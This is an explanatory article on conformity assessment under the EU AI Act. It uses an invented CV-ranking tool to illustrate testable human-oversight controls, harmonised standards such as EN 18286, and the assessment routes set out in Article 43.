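# Auditable controls and conformity assessment for AI systems under mandatory regulation

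## What is checked, by whom, and what counts as evidence

Conformity assessment means showing that a product, service or organisation meets written requirements. European manufacturers of toys, lifts and medical devices have done it for decades. The European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act (the AI Act), in force since August 2024, extends the practice to AI systems that can harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights. Its duties start in stages. From December 2027, a company that sells an AI system in the EU for recruitment or similar uses must be able to show that the system complies.

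A control is a defined action or technical safeguard, with an owner and a record, meant to keep a system within a requirement. It gives an inspector something to look up, which a written promise such as "We use AI fairly" does not. For example, a restaurant has to keep its chilled food cold, so each morning the head chef reads the fridge thermometer, writes the temperature on a sheet, initials it, and throws the food away if the reading is above 5 °C. An outsider who arrives in March can check February's sheet to see whether the chef took the readings, or at least recorded taking them.

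### High-risk systems and the CV-ranking example

The AI Act places its strictest requirements on "high-risk" AI systems, and a system can enter that category in two ways. One, which the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) briefing calls the product safety route, covers AI that is a regulated product, or a safety component of one, where EU law already requires an outside assessment. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, narrowed this route by specifying that a component that only assists users or improves performance is not a safety component unless its failure would endanger health and safety.

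An AI system can also be classed as high-risk because its use is listed in Annex III to the Act. Most of the listed uses concern people's rights and opportunities. Examples on the European Commission's *AI Act* page include exam scoring, credit scoring that can deny someone a loan, remote biometric identification, and CV-sorting software for recruitment.

In an invented example, a software company sells a tool that ranks CVs, and an employer uses it to handle 40,000 applications a year. A recruiter must review an application before the tool can reject it.

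The tool is high-risk on the European Commission's reading, even though a recruiter reviews its output and has the last word. The Commission's *Employment* page discusses a very similar tool, which scores candidates and produces a "top 5" that recruiters are free to override. The Commission counts it as high-risk because the scores are still a primary input to the decision. Software that only files the contents of CVs in a searchable database, or only schedules interviews, is exempt from the strict requirements because it performs a narrow procedural task. The distinction depends on how much the system influences who gets the job. The recruiter's review is one of the controls through which the tool is supposed to comply, so somebody has to check it.

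### Four levels of claim

The employer can make four quite different claims about that review.

| Level | The claim | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | A person decides on every rejection | A policy signed by the head of recruitment |
| Design | The software holds each proposed rejection in a queue and releases no letter until a recruiter has recorded a decision | The workflow settings, and a trial attempt to send a letter without a review |
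| Operation | Between January and June, a recruiter reviewed every rejected application before the letter went out | Logs and case files for a sample of real rejections |
| Outcome | The tool and the recruiters together did not turn away suitable people, or members of one group more than another without good reason | An analysis of who applied and who got through |

A policy only states intent. A company can have a policy requiring human review while its software sends rejection letters automatically. To establish more than intent, a checker needs a design test, which shows that the control exists and would meet the requirement if it ran as described.

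An operating test establishes that the control ran correctly on real cases over a period. A good design cannot substitute for this test. Suppose the employer rejects nine in ten applicants, which means 36,000 reviews a year. At three minutes each, the reviews take 1,800 hours, roughly the working year of one full-time recruiter. Another employer with the same caseload sets aside only one afternoon a week, or about 200 hours a year. That leaves twenty seconds for each review. Both would pass the design test because their queue, button and recorded decisions look the same.

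The Commission evidently expects this gap. One example on its *Employment* page is a background-check tool whose process formally includes human review, but in practice the tool's risk flags largely determine which candidates advance. Another is a ride-hailing platform where humans formally oversee drivers' pay, but the algorithm alone sets it and appeals rarely change anything. The Commission wrote these as illustrations to help companies classify their systems, so they don't show how often oversight fails in this way.

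Evidence that a control operates does not show that it achieves its purpose. Recruiters using an AI tool that ranks candidates can open every file, read it carefully, and still follow the ranking because they see the score first. Case-by-case review is also unlikely to catch a small, systematic bias. If the tool ranks women slightly lower than equally qualified men, a recruiter reviewing one rejected CV at a time will find each rejection defensible. The pattern appears only when someone compares results across thousands of cases.

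Outcome data cannot replace evidence that a control was carried out. For a hiring tool, these data are always incomplete, since nobody learns how the rejected applicants would have performed in the job. Outcomes can also be good without the control. In a year when the tool's ranking happens to be even-handed, the shortlist will look fine even if no recruiter opened a file, and the employer will have no protection when the next version of the tool is worse.

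### Who answers for what

In the invented case, the software company is the provider and the employer is the deployer. The European Commission's *Article 3* page gives the Act's definitions. A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name, for money or free of charge. A deployer uses a system under its own authority for anything other than personal, non-professional purposes. An employer that commissioned a ranking tool and ran it under its own name would be both.

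Neither the provider nor the employer alone holds the evidence for all four levels. The provider knows how it built and tested the ranking, while the employer knows how many recruiters it assigned to the queue and what they did there.

Providers of employment systems, such as the CV tool, and of most other systems in Annex III assess themselves under a procedure called internal control, according to the European Commission's *Article 43* page. Within that annex, only biometric systems can currently involve a notified body, which is an independent organisation that an EU state has designated to carry out conformity assessments. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) wrongly lists employment systems among those that notified bodies evaluate before deployment.

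Public authorities check AI systems mainly after release. Each EU country has market surveillance authorities, which inspect products and systems on the market and can order corrections. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, does the same work for certain systems, and the European Union's amending regulation widened its share. The office now has sole charge of AI built into the largest online platforms and search engines, and of most systems whose provider, or another firm in the same group, also developed the underlying general-purpose model (one that can perform many different tasks, such as a large language model).

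The AI Office supervises the software company if it built the CV tool's ranking on a language model it trained itself, and a national authority does if it licensed the model from an unrelated developer. The employer, as an ordinary customer, answers to the national authority in either case. Where the AI Office is in charge, its officials may enter business premises, examine and copy data, question staff, and order a company to give them access to the system and explain it. They can therefore look for evidence of operation themselves instead of relying on what the company chooses to send.

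### Audit, inspection, certification and conformity assessment

ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the international vocabulary for the field, distinguishes between these four terms, though people often use them interchangeably. The easiest way to remember the differences is by the question each activity is used to answer.

- **Conformity assessment:** has somebody demonstrated that the stated requirements are fulfilled? This is the umbrella term, and the answer can be no. The AI Act uses it more narrowly, for the demonstration that a high-risk system meets the Act's own technical and organisational requirements.
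- **Audit:** to what extent does the evidence show that requirements fixed in advance are fulfilled? Without requirements fixed in advance, an auditor does not know which information to collect.
- **Inspection:** does this particular thing conform? The inspector examines it and compares it with detailed requirements or, where the requirements are general, relies on professional judgement. In EU law the word also covers officials' visits to a company's premises.
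- **Certification:** will an independent third party issue a statement that the requirements are fulfilled? When the provider itself issues the statement, the term is declaration.

A certificate is only as reliable as the examination behind it, because the signature adds no evidence. ISO/IEC point out that a statement of conformity is not in itself a legal guarantee.

Assessments are classified by the assessor's relationship to the provider and the product. A first-party assessment is one carried out by the provider or by a consultant working under its control. An employer that sends its own staff to examine the software company's testing carries out a second-party assessment, because it has an interest in using the product. A third-party assessor must be independent of the provider and have no such interest. A vendor that advertises an "external audit" of its CV tool may mean any of the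 three.

The internal control procedure for the CV tool is a first-party assessment that ends in a declaration. According to the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control*, the provider verifies that its quality management system complies with the Act, examines its own technical documentation against the requirements, and verifies its design and development process. Where a notified body takes part, it too examines the quality management system and the technical documentation, and then keeps the quality management system under surveillance, according to the European Commission's *Annex VII* page.

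All of this happens before the employer receives its first application through the tool. The provider may run trials in real-world conditions before release, which can show early how recruiters behave. Apart from such trials, a pre-market assessment covers the tool's design but not the employer's daily practice. For claims in general, ISO/IEC use "validation" for confirming that a claim about future use is plausible, and "verification" for confirming that a claim about past events is true. An assessment before sale can at best validate the claim that recruiters will review every rejection. Verifying it requires records from a period of real use.

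### Product safety and financial auditing

Two older professions have shaped how people check AI systems, and they look at different things.

Product-safety law in the EU used to put every technical detail into legislation, and in some sectors public authorities issued the certificates themselves. This was slow, partly because member states had to agree unanimously. In 1985 the EU decided to limit legislation to essential requirements and leave the technical detail to European standards bodies, which set it out in what are now called harmonised standards. A package of laws in 2008 added common rules for assessment bodies and market surveillance. Under this system, the CE mark on a toaster or a toy is the manufacturer's own indication that the product complies, not an official seal of approval. Providers of high-risk AI systems use the mark in the same way under the AI Act.

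This method suits products that do not change after they are made. If one toaster passes the tests and the factory keeps building that model to the same design, the result holds for the rest of the production run.

Auditors of company accounts cannot recheck every payment a large firm made in a year, so they test the controls meant to prevent improper payments. Suppose a firm requires a second manager to approve any payment above €10,000. The auditor reads the rule, confirms that the payment software enforces it, then draws a sample of the year's payments and looks for the approval and its date. For some items the auditor may repeat the check or calculation and compare the results, which is called re-performance. If approvals are missing, the auditor can no longer rely on the control and has to examine more of the payments directly. In the United States, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 requires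 the management of listed companies to assess controls over financial reporting every year. At larger companies, the outside auditor must also give an opinion on those controls.

Such testing needs records that exist before the auditor arrives. Verma and colleagues quote the accounting scholar Michael Power, who described audit as "an active process of making things auditable". They accordingly define an AI system's auditability by whether an outsider can find, open and trace its data, decisions and processes. Their review of the research found that AI developers often regard documentation as time-consuming and optional, and that system logging is frequently inadequate. Accountants had generations to develop the habit of keeping vouchers and ledgers, and much of AI development does not yet have an equivalent.

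The AI Act takes its legal form from product safety law, with the CE mark, notified bodies and market surveillance. But several of its requirements, including logging, human oversight and monitoring after release, concern conduct over time, and auditing methods suit these better. Other rules borrow from auditing more openly, such as the EU's independent audits of large online platforms, New York City's bias audits of hiring tools and some of the new US state laws on frontier AI developers.

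The CV tool shows a limit of assessing an AI system as a product. Under Article 43, a provider must repeat the conformity assessment after a substantial modification, meaning a change to the system that the original assessment did not foresee and that affects its compliance or its intended purpose. If the employer loses half its recruiters and the time spent on each rejected application falls from three minutes to a few seconds, no new assessment is due, because the software has not changed. Only a test of the control in operation would reveal the drop.

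## Turning a legal duty into a control that can be tested

Article 14 of the AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. "Effective oversight" is too general for an auditor to test by sampling cases and counting failures. Before an operating test can be run, someone has to decide what the recruiter must do, how often, and which result would show that the recruiter did not do it.

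### The procedure

The first step is to split the article into single requirements. Article 14(4), for example, lists five things that people overseeing a system must be able to do: understand its capacities and limits, stay aware of the tendency to trust its output too readily (automation bias), interpret the output correctly, disregard or override it, and stop the system. An employer could have a stop button but never train anyone to interpret a score, and a single verdict on "human oversight" would hide that gap. In *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026) split Articles 9 to 15 and Annex IV, which lists the contents of the technical documentation, into 94 checklist items. They worked with a bank's software and compliance teams and added 488 questions, from one to 22 per item, to help developers gather evidence.

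Splitting the duty also shows who has to act. The provider can build oversight measures into the system, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or both. The deployer must then assign oversight to competent, trained staff with enough authority. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) traces this duty to Article 26.

The next step is to write a control for each requirement. Each control needs an owner, a trigger, an action, a frequency, a threshold at which the result stops being acceptable, and a record. The restaurant's fridge check has all six. For instance, its trigger is the start of the working day, and its threshold is 5 °C.

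The last step is to name the check, the evidence it needs and the result that would count as failure. This has to happen before anyone collects the evidence, because an employer that looks at its figures first can explain away almost any of them. It could cite a low number of overrides as evidence that the tool is accurate, or a high number as evidence that recruiters are alert.

### The mapping by Buscemi and colleagues

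Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act*, did much of the splitting for high-risk systems in general. They grouped the Act's duties under eleven requirements. Seven come from ethics guidelines that an expert group wrote for the European Commission in 2019:

- human oversight and respect for people's autonomy
- reliability, safety and resistance to attack
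- protection of personal data, and data quality
- openness about how the system works
- fair treatment of different groups
- effects on society and the environment
- clear responsibility for the system and its results

Those guidelines predate the Act and are not binding, so the researchers used them only as headings for sorting the binding duties. They added quality management, risk management, technical documentation and record-keeping, which the guidelines cover only in part.

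The eleven requirements are divided into 48 sub-requirements, with 66 activities for verifying them. The researchers based these on international standards, an audit manual from ISACA (a professional association for IT auditors), established data protection practice and, where those had too little technical detail, research papers. They accept that the same duties could be split differently depending on the sector and the risk.

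Buscemi and colleagues class each activity as either a "control", meaning a process-based safeguard such as documentation or assigned responsibilities, or a "test", meaning an empirical evaluation of how the system behaves. Each activity also has one or more of four targets: the data, the model, the organisation's processes, or the final product, meaning the deployed system and its effects on users. The targets help to divide up the work. Fairness, for example, requires checking the dataset for gaps, comparing the model's results across groups, and trying the finished product with a screen reader.

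Of the 66 activities, 53 are controls and 13 are tests. All seven activities for human oversight are controls, such as confirming that an operator can take over at any time and ensuring that tamper-evident logs record the system's actions and decisions. None involves checking whether operators notice when the system is wrong. In some of the tests, the assessor only checks whether the developer did any testing, for instance whether anyone tried to attack the system. The mapping helps an assessor decide where to look, but it sets no thresholds, so the assessor still has to decide what counts as failing.

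The researchers tried the mapping on a real system at Scania, the Swedish vehicle manufacturer, that uses AI to monitor a vehicle's internal network for cyberattacks. Some entries in their results describe finished work, such as running early models under heavy simulated traffic and testing the system with artificial attacks. Others are instructions for future work, such as ensuring that the system falls back on simpler rules when its confidence drops, or providing a datasheet for the training data. The entry on manual override concerns engineers and operators correcting the system during development, so it provides little evidence about oversight on the road. No entry records a pass or a fail. The case shows that the mapping can organise the evidence for a complicated product, but it does not show that the mapping can distinguish a compliant system from a non-compliant one.

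### Human oversight of the CV tool

The employer with the CV-ranking tool might begin with "a human stays in charge". An outsider could not show that the employer had failed this control, because any arrangement that involves a person satisfies it. "A recruiter reviews every rejection" is better, because a single rejection letter sent without a review would breach it. But a recruiter who clicks through the queue without opening a file would still pass. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026), a paper on the roles people play in running AI systems, argues that such rubber-stamping provides no meaningful oversight and does not satisfy Article 14.

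For the ability to override the tool, a fuller control could look like this. The numbers are invented.

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Owner | The employer's head of recruitment |
| Trigger | The tool proposes to reject an application |
| Action | A trained recruiter reads the CV and enters a provisional decision before the software reveals the score. The recruiter then makes the final decision, and needs no manager's approval to overrule the tool |
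| Frequency | Every proposed rejection, before the letter goes out |
| Threshold | No letter without a final decision, and no more than 20 reviews per recruiter per hour |
| Record | The recruiter's name, the times of opening and deciding, the tool's proposal, both decisions and the reason |

The provider has to build the queue, the hidden score and the record, while the employer has to supply the recruiters and give them enough time.

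For the design test, the auditor uses a copy of the software to try to send a rejection letter without a recruiter's decision. The control fails if the letter goes out. For the operating test, the auditor compares six months of letters, usually a sample, with the recorded decisions. The control fails if any letter was sent before its decision, or if a recruiter closed more than 20 files in any hour. The employer that set aside only one afternoon a week would fail this test because it would average 180 files an hour.

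Neither test shows whether recruiters catch the tool's mistakes. In its guide to Article 14, Spain's AI supervisor, AESIA (2025), suggests that the provider build in a "forced error" mode, which deliberately produces some wrong outputs so that the deployer can see whether staff notice. The employer could put 50 strong applications with wrongly low scores into a training queue, and count it as a failure if recruiters reject more than five. AESIA restricts the mode to test environments because errors planted in live use could lead to real ones. Recruiters may therefore know they are being watched, which makes a pass less informative than a fail.

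The planted errors also help to interpret the live records. If recruiters overturned none of the 36,000 proposed rejections in a year, the tool may have been right every time, or the recruiters may have stopped thinking about the cases. If they also miss most of the planted errors, the second explanation is probably right.

AESIA generally recommends that a person validate each action in high-risk uses ("human in the loop") and is wary of review after the fact ("human on the loop"). *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, however, argues that a good on-the-loop arrangement may protect people better. It defines an overseer as someone outside the ordinary chain of decisions who can step in. The CV tool needs both kinds of oversight, because reviewing rejections one at a time can miss a small bias. The employer should therefore have another control, in which someone who does not review individual rejections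 compares rejection rates every month and can suspend the tool.

Software can enforce part of this. *SARC* (2026), a framework for AI agents (systems that carry out tasks in several steps with little supervision), turns Article 14 into a rule that the software checks before the agent acts. The software passes the case to a person, waits up to 600 seconds, and refuses the action if nobody answers. In the CV tool, refusal would have to mean sending no letter and keeping the application open. The rule is easy to verify, but it sets only a maximum time, so a recruiter who approves after two seconds still complies.

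The other abilities in Article 14(4) need their own controls. For the stop function, the employer's IT lead could halt a test copy of the system every quarter. The test would fail if the system produced a new ranking more than one minute after the halt, or if any application disappeared from the queue.

### One control for each article

The table applies the same procedure to Articles 9 to 15 for the CV tool. The controls are illustrative, and several types of evidence come from the toolkit by Punzi and colleagues.

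| Article and duty | Example of a control | Evidence | How far it can be checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9: risk management | Before each release, the product head decides whether each remaining risk is acceptable and writes down why | Risk register, comparison of scores across groups, signed decisions | Only by judgement: the record shows that someone decided, not that the decision was sound |
| 10: data governance | Before each round of testing, the data lead compares the test CVs with the real applicant pool and investigates any group whose share differs by more than five percentage points | Dataset version, comparison report, follow-up notes | Partly: an auditor can repeat the comparison, but whether five points is strict enough is a judgement |
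| 11: technical documentation | The release manager blocks a release if a required heading is empty or the file describes another version | The file, its version history, the released software | Fully, for completeness and version. Whether the contents are true needs separate checks |
| 12: record-keeping | The system logs every ranking with its time and model version, and an engineer runs known test applications through it each week | Log entries matched to the test applications | Fully, for the events on the list |
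| 13: instructions for deployers | Before each release, the provider updates the stated limits on languages and CV formats, and ten recruiters answer questions on them | Instructions, test results, recruiters' answers | Partly: the content can be checked, but ten recruiters are weak evidence that everyone will understand it |
| 14: human oversight | A recruiter decides on every proposed rejection before the letter goes out | Decision records, letters, results with planted errors | Partly: an auditor can verify the decisions and their timing, but sees attention only indirectly |
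| 15: accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | The test lead runs a fixed set of CVs before each release and blocks it if accuracy falls below the declared level | Test set, code, results | Partly: an auditor can re-perform the test, but whether the declared level is high enough is a judgement |

In most of the rows marked "partly", an auditor can establish whether someone followed a rule, but whether the rule is strict enough is a matter of judgement. The Act's wording makes that judgement difficult.

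### Why "appropriate" resists testing

Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy. To test that, an auditor needs a measure, a set of test cases and a minimum score, none of which the article specifies. For a CV-screening tool, the measure could be agreement with experienced recruiters, but then a tool that copies their prejudices would score well. It could also be how well the tool predicts job performance, but nobody knows how rejected applicants would have performed.

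The article is vague because it applies to CV tools, exam scoring and systems that help manage road traffic, and any single figure would be too strict for some of them and too lax for others. A recital (an explanatory passage at the start of the Act) ties the right level to the system's purpose and the state of the art, which keeps changing.

In *AIReg-Bench*, Marino, Hunter and colleagues (2025) measured how closely legally trained people agree when they apply such wording. They used a language model to write 120 excerpts of technical documentation for fictional high-risk systems, each addressing one of five articles. Three people from a team of six law students, graduates and qualified lawyers scored each excerpt from 1 (very unlikely to comply) to 5 (very likely). Their agreement was 0.651 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. Average disagreement was highest for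 Articles 10 and 15. One credit-scoring system received scores of 1, 5 and 5 under Article 9.

Another excerpt described a system that predicts traffic hazards. According to its documentation, outlying districts had about 35% of the roads but less than 12% of the incident reports in the data, and the system underestimated risk there. Despite this disclosure, the reviewers gave the excerpt 2, 3 and 3. The reviewer who chose 2 explained that Article 10 "has few brightline requirements", so it was unclear how bad the data had to be to get a 1.

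Some of the disagreement came from the reviewers rather than the law. One was consistently strict and another consistently lenient, and agreement rises to 0.786 when those two are excluded. A provider may still be assessed by someone just as strict or lenient. Experienced assessors with access to the system itself might agree more often than this team, which worked from short excerpts.

Under Article 14(5) of the Act, a deployer may not act on a match from a remote biometric identification system unless at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, with some exceptions for policing and border control. An auditor can check the number of confirmations. Most of the Act's other duties have no such number, although European standards may supply some of the detail. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) points to prEN 18229-1, a draft on logging, transparency and human oversight, and EN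 18286 covers quality management.

Until then, the organisation has to choose its own number and justify it. Punzi and colleagues ask providers which accuracy threshold they set and how they chose it, but don't propose one. They also show how to measure a vague duty. A deployer that identifies certain risks must suspend the system "without undue delay", and in their toolkit they suggest recording the time between the first risk warning in the log and the suspension. Someone still has to decide whether six hours, for example, is too long. It helps to report whether the tool met a 90% target separately from whether 90% is enough, because the two findings rest on different evidence.

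### The Spanish checklists

AESIA's guides are an official attempt to make the duties practical. They came out of Spain's regulatory sandbox, in which companies worked through the Act's requirements with official guidance and a simulated conformity assessment. The guides are not binding, and the December 2025 versions predate the July 2026 amendments to the Act.

The guides come with spreadsheets for twelve requirements, which AESIA (2025) explains in a separate manual. For each paragraph of an article, a company rates how difficult each suggested measure would be and how far it has got with it. The spreadsheet turns these ratings into a work plan. Companies can also propose their own measures, which a government department accepted or rejected in the sandbox. The approach helps companies that do not know where to begin, and it avoids forcing one solution on very different systems.

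The spreadsheet's ratings don't go far enough to show compliance. The highest is "documented and implemented", which the spreadsheet converts to "full adaptation". There is no rating for a measure that someone has tested or shown to work over a period. The guide to human oversight has a similar gap. Its 32 suggested items of documentation are all manuals or documents describing requirements, procedures and functions. Even for the forced-error mode, the guide suggests a manual describing the function rather than results from using it.

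### The box-ticking objection

A company that has to produce evidence will tend to produce whatever is easiest to count, such as policies, training certificates and clicks in a review queue, rather than evidence of attention and independent judgement. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) gives the example of sending every action of an AI agent to a human reviewer, which satisfies the letter of Article 14 but defeats its purpose. A person who faces thousands of requests a day will soon approve them without reading them.

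*From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026) argues that a log may satisfy the letter of the recording duty and still be useless as evidence of oversight. An entry reading "approved, 14:02" does not show what the recruiter saw or whether they could have refused. Thresholds can also be met without a real review. Under a limit of 20 reviews an hour, a recruiter can open a file, do something else for three minutes, and then approve the rejection.

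This is a good objection to badly chosen controls but a weaker reason to abandon the method, because the alternative is to rely on an assessor's overall impression. One credit-scoring system judged that way received a 1 and two 5s. With a written control, a critic can at least object that the threshold is too low.

It is better to choose failure conditions close to the purpose of the duty. A recruiter who lets the time pass without reviewing anything satisfies the time limit but misses the planted errors. The monthly comparison of rejection rates may also reveal a bias that careful reviewers overlooked. Each check has its own weakness, but it is hard to pass all of them without doing most of the review. Requirements that nobody can turn into a test should stay on the list, because dropping them would make the results look better than they are. They should be marked as matters of judgement,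 with a named assessor and written reasons.

Planted errors work as a test because the employer knows which applicants should have got through. They can't test whether the product head is right to call a risk acceptable, because there is no known correct answer to compare that judgement with. For the core of Article 9, a control can at most record who accepted the risk, on what evidence and for what reasons, so that someone else can disagree.

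## Choosing the yardstick and the assessment route

The maker of the CV-ranking tool has to set its own thresholds for most of Articles 9 to 15 and then judge itself against them. The EU intends European standards to supply some of these thresholds. The standards also affect who carries out the assessment, because some providers may assess their own systems only if they have applied the standards in full.

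### How a standard gains legal force

A harmonised standard is a European technical standard that the Commission has requested and then cited in the EU's Official Journal. Under Article 40 of the AI Act, it carries a presumption of conformity, which means authorities must treat a system that follows the standard as meeting the requirements the standard covers, unless someone shows otherwise.

Suppose a cited standard on human oversight limited recruiters to reviewing 20 rejections an hour (an invented figure). A provider that built this limit into its tool would not have to argue that 20 is low enough. An authority that disagreed would have to show that the tool fails Article 14 even though it follows the standard. The provider could instead set the limit at 40, but it would then have to justify that number itself.

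The European Commission described the procedure in a reply to the European Ombudsman. The Commission sends a request to the European standards organisations, which for AI are CEN and CENELEC, and their joint committee, JTC 21, writes the drafts. Officials compare the finished text with the Act and the request, and the Commission then decides whether to cite it. Until the Commission cites it, a standard gives no presumption of conformity. Even after citation, the European Parliament or a member state can object, and the Commission may then keep, restrict or withdraw the citation.

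If the standards organisations fail to deliver, Article 41 lets the Commission write "common specifications" itself, which carry the same presumption.

### EN 18286, the first standard for the Act

Article 17 requires every provider of a high-risk system to have a quality management system, meaning the procedures and responsibilities through which a company makes sure that it builds, tests and monitors every release properly. CEN and CENELEC adopted a standard on quality management, EN 18286:2026, on 12 July 2026. Its citation took effect on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert, a database of digital regulation.

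CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), the draft sent out for comment in October 2025, defines quality as compliance with all the requirements of the Act that apply to providers. It has the provider work out which rules apply, write a compliance strategy, assign responsibilities and check that staff are competent. It also covers data management, testing before release, suppliers, changes to the system, monitoring after sale and serious incidents. An annex describes how to consult people whose fundamental rights the system may affect.

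For the CV tool, these headings would become items such as a written test procedure for each release and a named person who can block it. The headings don't specify how accurate the ranking has to be. A company can follow good procedures and still sell a poor ranking tool, so CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* goes too far when it says the standard "changes everything". An auditor who finds that the vendor conforms to EN 18286 has assessed the vendor's organisation and still has to test the product.

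Like other harmonised standards, EN 18286 has an Annex ZA, which matches its clauses to the legal provisions they are meant to cover. A provider should read this annex first, because the presumption of conformity applies only to the provisions covered. Of these, CEN-CENELEC single out Article 17.

The presumption of conformity may not legally extend to Article 17. Article 40(1) attaches it to Section 2 of the Act's chapter on high-risk systems, which contains the requirements for the system itself (Articles 8 to 15), whereas Article 17 is in Section 3, among the obligations of providers. The European Commission's request to the standards organisations likewise tied the presumption to Articles 9 to 15. In the July 2026 amendment, the European Union left Article 40(1) unchanged but added a paragraph that refers to a presumption for "requirements or obligations" in both sections. The Commission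 evidently expects EN 18286 to provide the presumption for Article 17, and authorities will probably accept that, but a provider whose case depended on it could still have to argue the point in court.

The other requested standards are further behind. iTeh Standards' *prEN 18229-1* (2026) lists the logging standard as a draft, and iTeh Standards' *prEN 18282* (2026) lists the cybersecurity standard as a draft, both dated July 2026. The logging draft once covered transparency and human oversight too, but its July title mentions only logging. Until the Commission cites standards for these subjects, a provider can use the drafts for ideas, but following them gives no presumption of conformity.

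The 2026 amendment confirms that a high-risk system that meets the essential requirements of the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, a law on the security of connected products, also meets the cybersecurity part of Article 15. This applies only to systems within the Act's scope, and only as far as the declaration made under the Act covers those requirements.

### Why an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate is weaker

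A vendor may hold a certificate for ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from 2023 on how organisations manage AI. The Commission has not cited it, so the certificate gives no presumption of conformity with the AI Act.

The two standards also differ in aim. ISO/IEC 42001 requires an organisation to set its own AI policy and objectives and to manage its work accordingly. A vendor could meet it and still lack the procedure that Article 17 requires for reporting serious incidents to EU authorities. EN 18286 bases its procedures on the Act's duties.

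Much of the work still carries over, and the draft of EN 18286 has an annex that maps its clauses to ISO/IEC 42001. An employer can treat the certificate as evidence that an outsider has looked at the vendor's management system. The employer should first check the certificate's scope, which may cover a different office or product line from the one that makes the CV tool.

### The dispute over who writes the standards

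In July 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group that monitors lobbying, complained to the European Ombudsman about JTC 21. According to the Ombudsman's summary, the group objected that the committee's members, the interests they represent and its minutes are not public, and that large technology companies prevail. The group had counted 143 members. Euronews (2025) reported that 55% of them represented companies or consultancies and 9% civil society.

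The European Commission (2025) had told the group that it was not responsible for what the standards organisations produce or how they produce it. The Ombudsman asked how this was consistent with *James Elliott Construction*, a 2016 judgment in which the EU's Court of Justice expected the Commission to monitor such work in detail. The Commission then accepted responsibility for monitoring the process and checking the result, but not for the drafting. Seven of its officials are registered as non-voting observers on the committee, and about a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts in February 2025.

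In November 2026 the European Ombudsman found no maladministration and judged the Commission's review of finished standards meaningful, but she wanted more openness (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

The membership figures come from the complainant, and the Commission could not check them because the department responsible said it had no documents showing the experts' affiliations. An industry majority does not prove that the standards are lax, since companies employ many of the people who know how to build these systems. But a standard for human oversight may have to set how many wrongly rejected applicants a recruiter can miss, and engineering knowledge alone does not settle that. Galvagna (2023), in *Inclusive AI governance*, argued that standards bodies seem to lack both the expertise and the legitimacy to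 interpret fundamental rights. If the threshold is too generous, the presumption of conformity still makes it the default across the EU, and the applicants it harms cannot find out who argued for it.

### Three assessment routes

Article 43 assigns each type of high-risk system to an assessment route. The July 2026 amendment rewrote the rules for regulated products but did not change the other two procedures, which are in Annexes VI and VII.

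| Route | Systems | Assessor | What the assessor can demand | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal control (Annex VI) | Employment, education, credit scoring and most other uses in Annex III. Biometric systems only if the provider has applied harmonised standards or common specifications in full | The provider | The provider works from its own records | Declaration and CE mark |
| Notified body (Annex VII) | Biometric systems, by choice or because standards are missing or only partly applied | A notified body | Documentation, data, further tests and, as a last resort, the model itself | Certificate, declaration and CE mark |
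| Existing product procedure (Article 43(3)) | AI in products such as medical devices, lifts and toys | Whoever assesses the product, often a notified body | What the product law allows, plus most of the powers in Annex VII | The product's usual documents, extended to the AI Act |

Under **internal control**, the provider itself checks its quality management system, documentation, development process and plan for monitoring the system after sale. The monitoring plan must match the documentation. Nobody outside the company has to see any of this before release. Annex VI does not require the checker to be independent of the developers, although a sensible provider would arrange that.

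The provider applies to a notified body of its choice and submits its quality management documents and the technical documentation for each system. The body examines both and gives reasons for its decision. It can have full access to the training, validation and testing data where its task requires it, and can ask for more evidence or more tests. If the provider's tests don't satisfy the body, it must run its own. It may examine the trained model and its parameters only on a reasoned request, after every other reasonable way of verifying compliance has proved insufficient.

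If the training data fail the requirements, the provider must retrain the system before applying again. After approval, the body audits the quality management system periodically and can visit the sites where the provider designs and tests the system.

When police, immigration or asylum authorities are going to use a biometric system, the market surveillance authority assesses it in place of a notified body. Since the 2026 amendment, the Commission has been responsible for outside assessments of systems that the AI Office supervises. It must delegate the work to a notified body, which acts on its behalf, and it can withdraw the task. The provider still pays the notified body directly.

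The availability of standards matters most for biometric providers. They may assess themselves only if they have applied harmonised standards or common specifications that cover the requirements for the system. EN 18286 does not meet this condition because it covers the organisation. Until the remaining standards are available, every biometric provider must use a notified body.

The manufacturer of a regulated product with an AI component, such as a medical device, follows the assessment procedure in that product's own law, and the assessor also checks the AI Act's requirements. The amended Article 43(3) clarifies that this includes assessing and monitoring the quality management system. A product that also appears in Annex III, for example as a biometric system, still follows the product route. Machinery no longer follows this route because the EU will write the AI requirements into its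 machinery law.

Some product laws let a manufacturer skip the outside assessment if it has applied harmonised standards. The amendment confirms that a manufacturer keeps this option when it adds a high-risk AI component, but only if it has also applied standards or common specifications covering all the AI Act's requirements for the system. Applying EN 18286 alone does not meet this condition.

### What the documents state

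After a successful assessment under Annex VII, the notified body issues a certificate for the technical documentation. The certificate names the body, identifies the system, and records any conditions and what the body concluded about that version from the evidence it saw. A certificate for a biometric system is valid for at most four years, and the body must reassess the system before extending the certificate.

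The provider issues the EU declaration of conformity whichever assessment route it takes. The declaration states that the system meets the Act, lists the standards used and makes the provider responsible for the system's compliance. The provider must keep it available to authorities for ten years. The list of standards is the most informative part for a buyer. If a CV vendor's declaration names only EN 18286, the vendor has used its own criteria for accuracy, data, logging and oversight.

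The provider places the CE mark in the product or its interface to show that it has completed all this. If a notified body took part, its identification number follows the mark. A mark without a number normally means that the provider carried out the assessment itself.

### Capacity and cost

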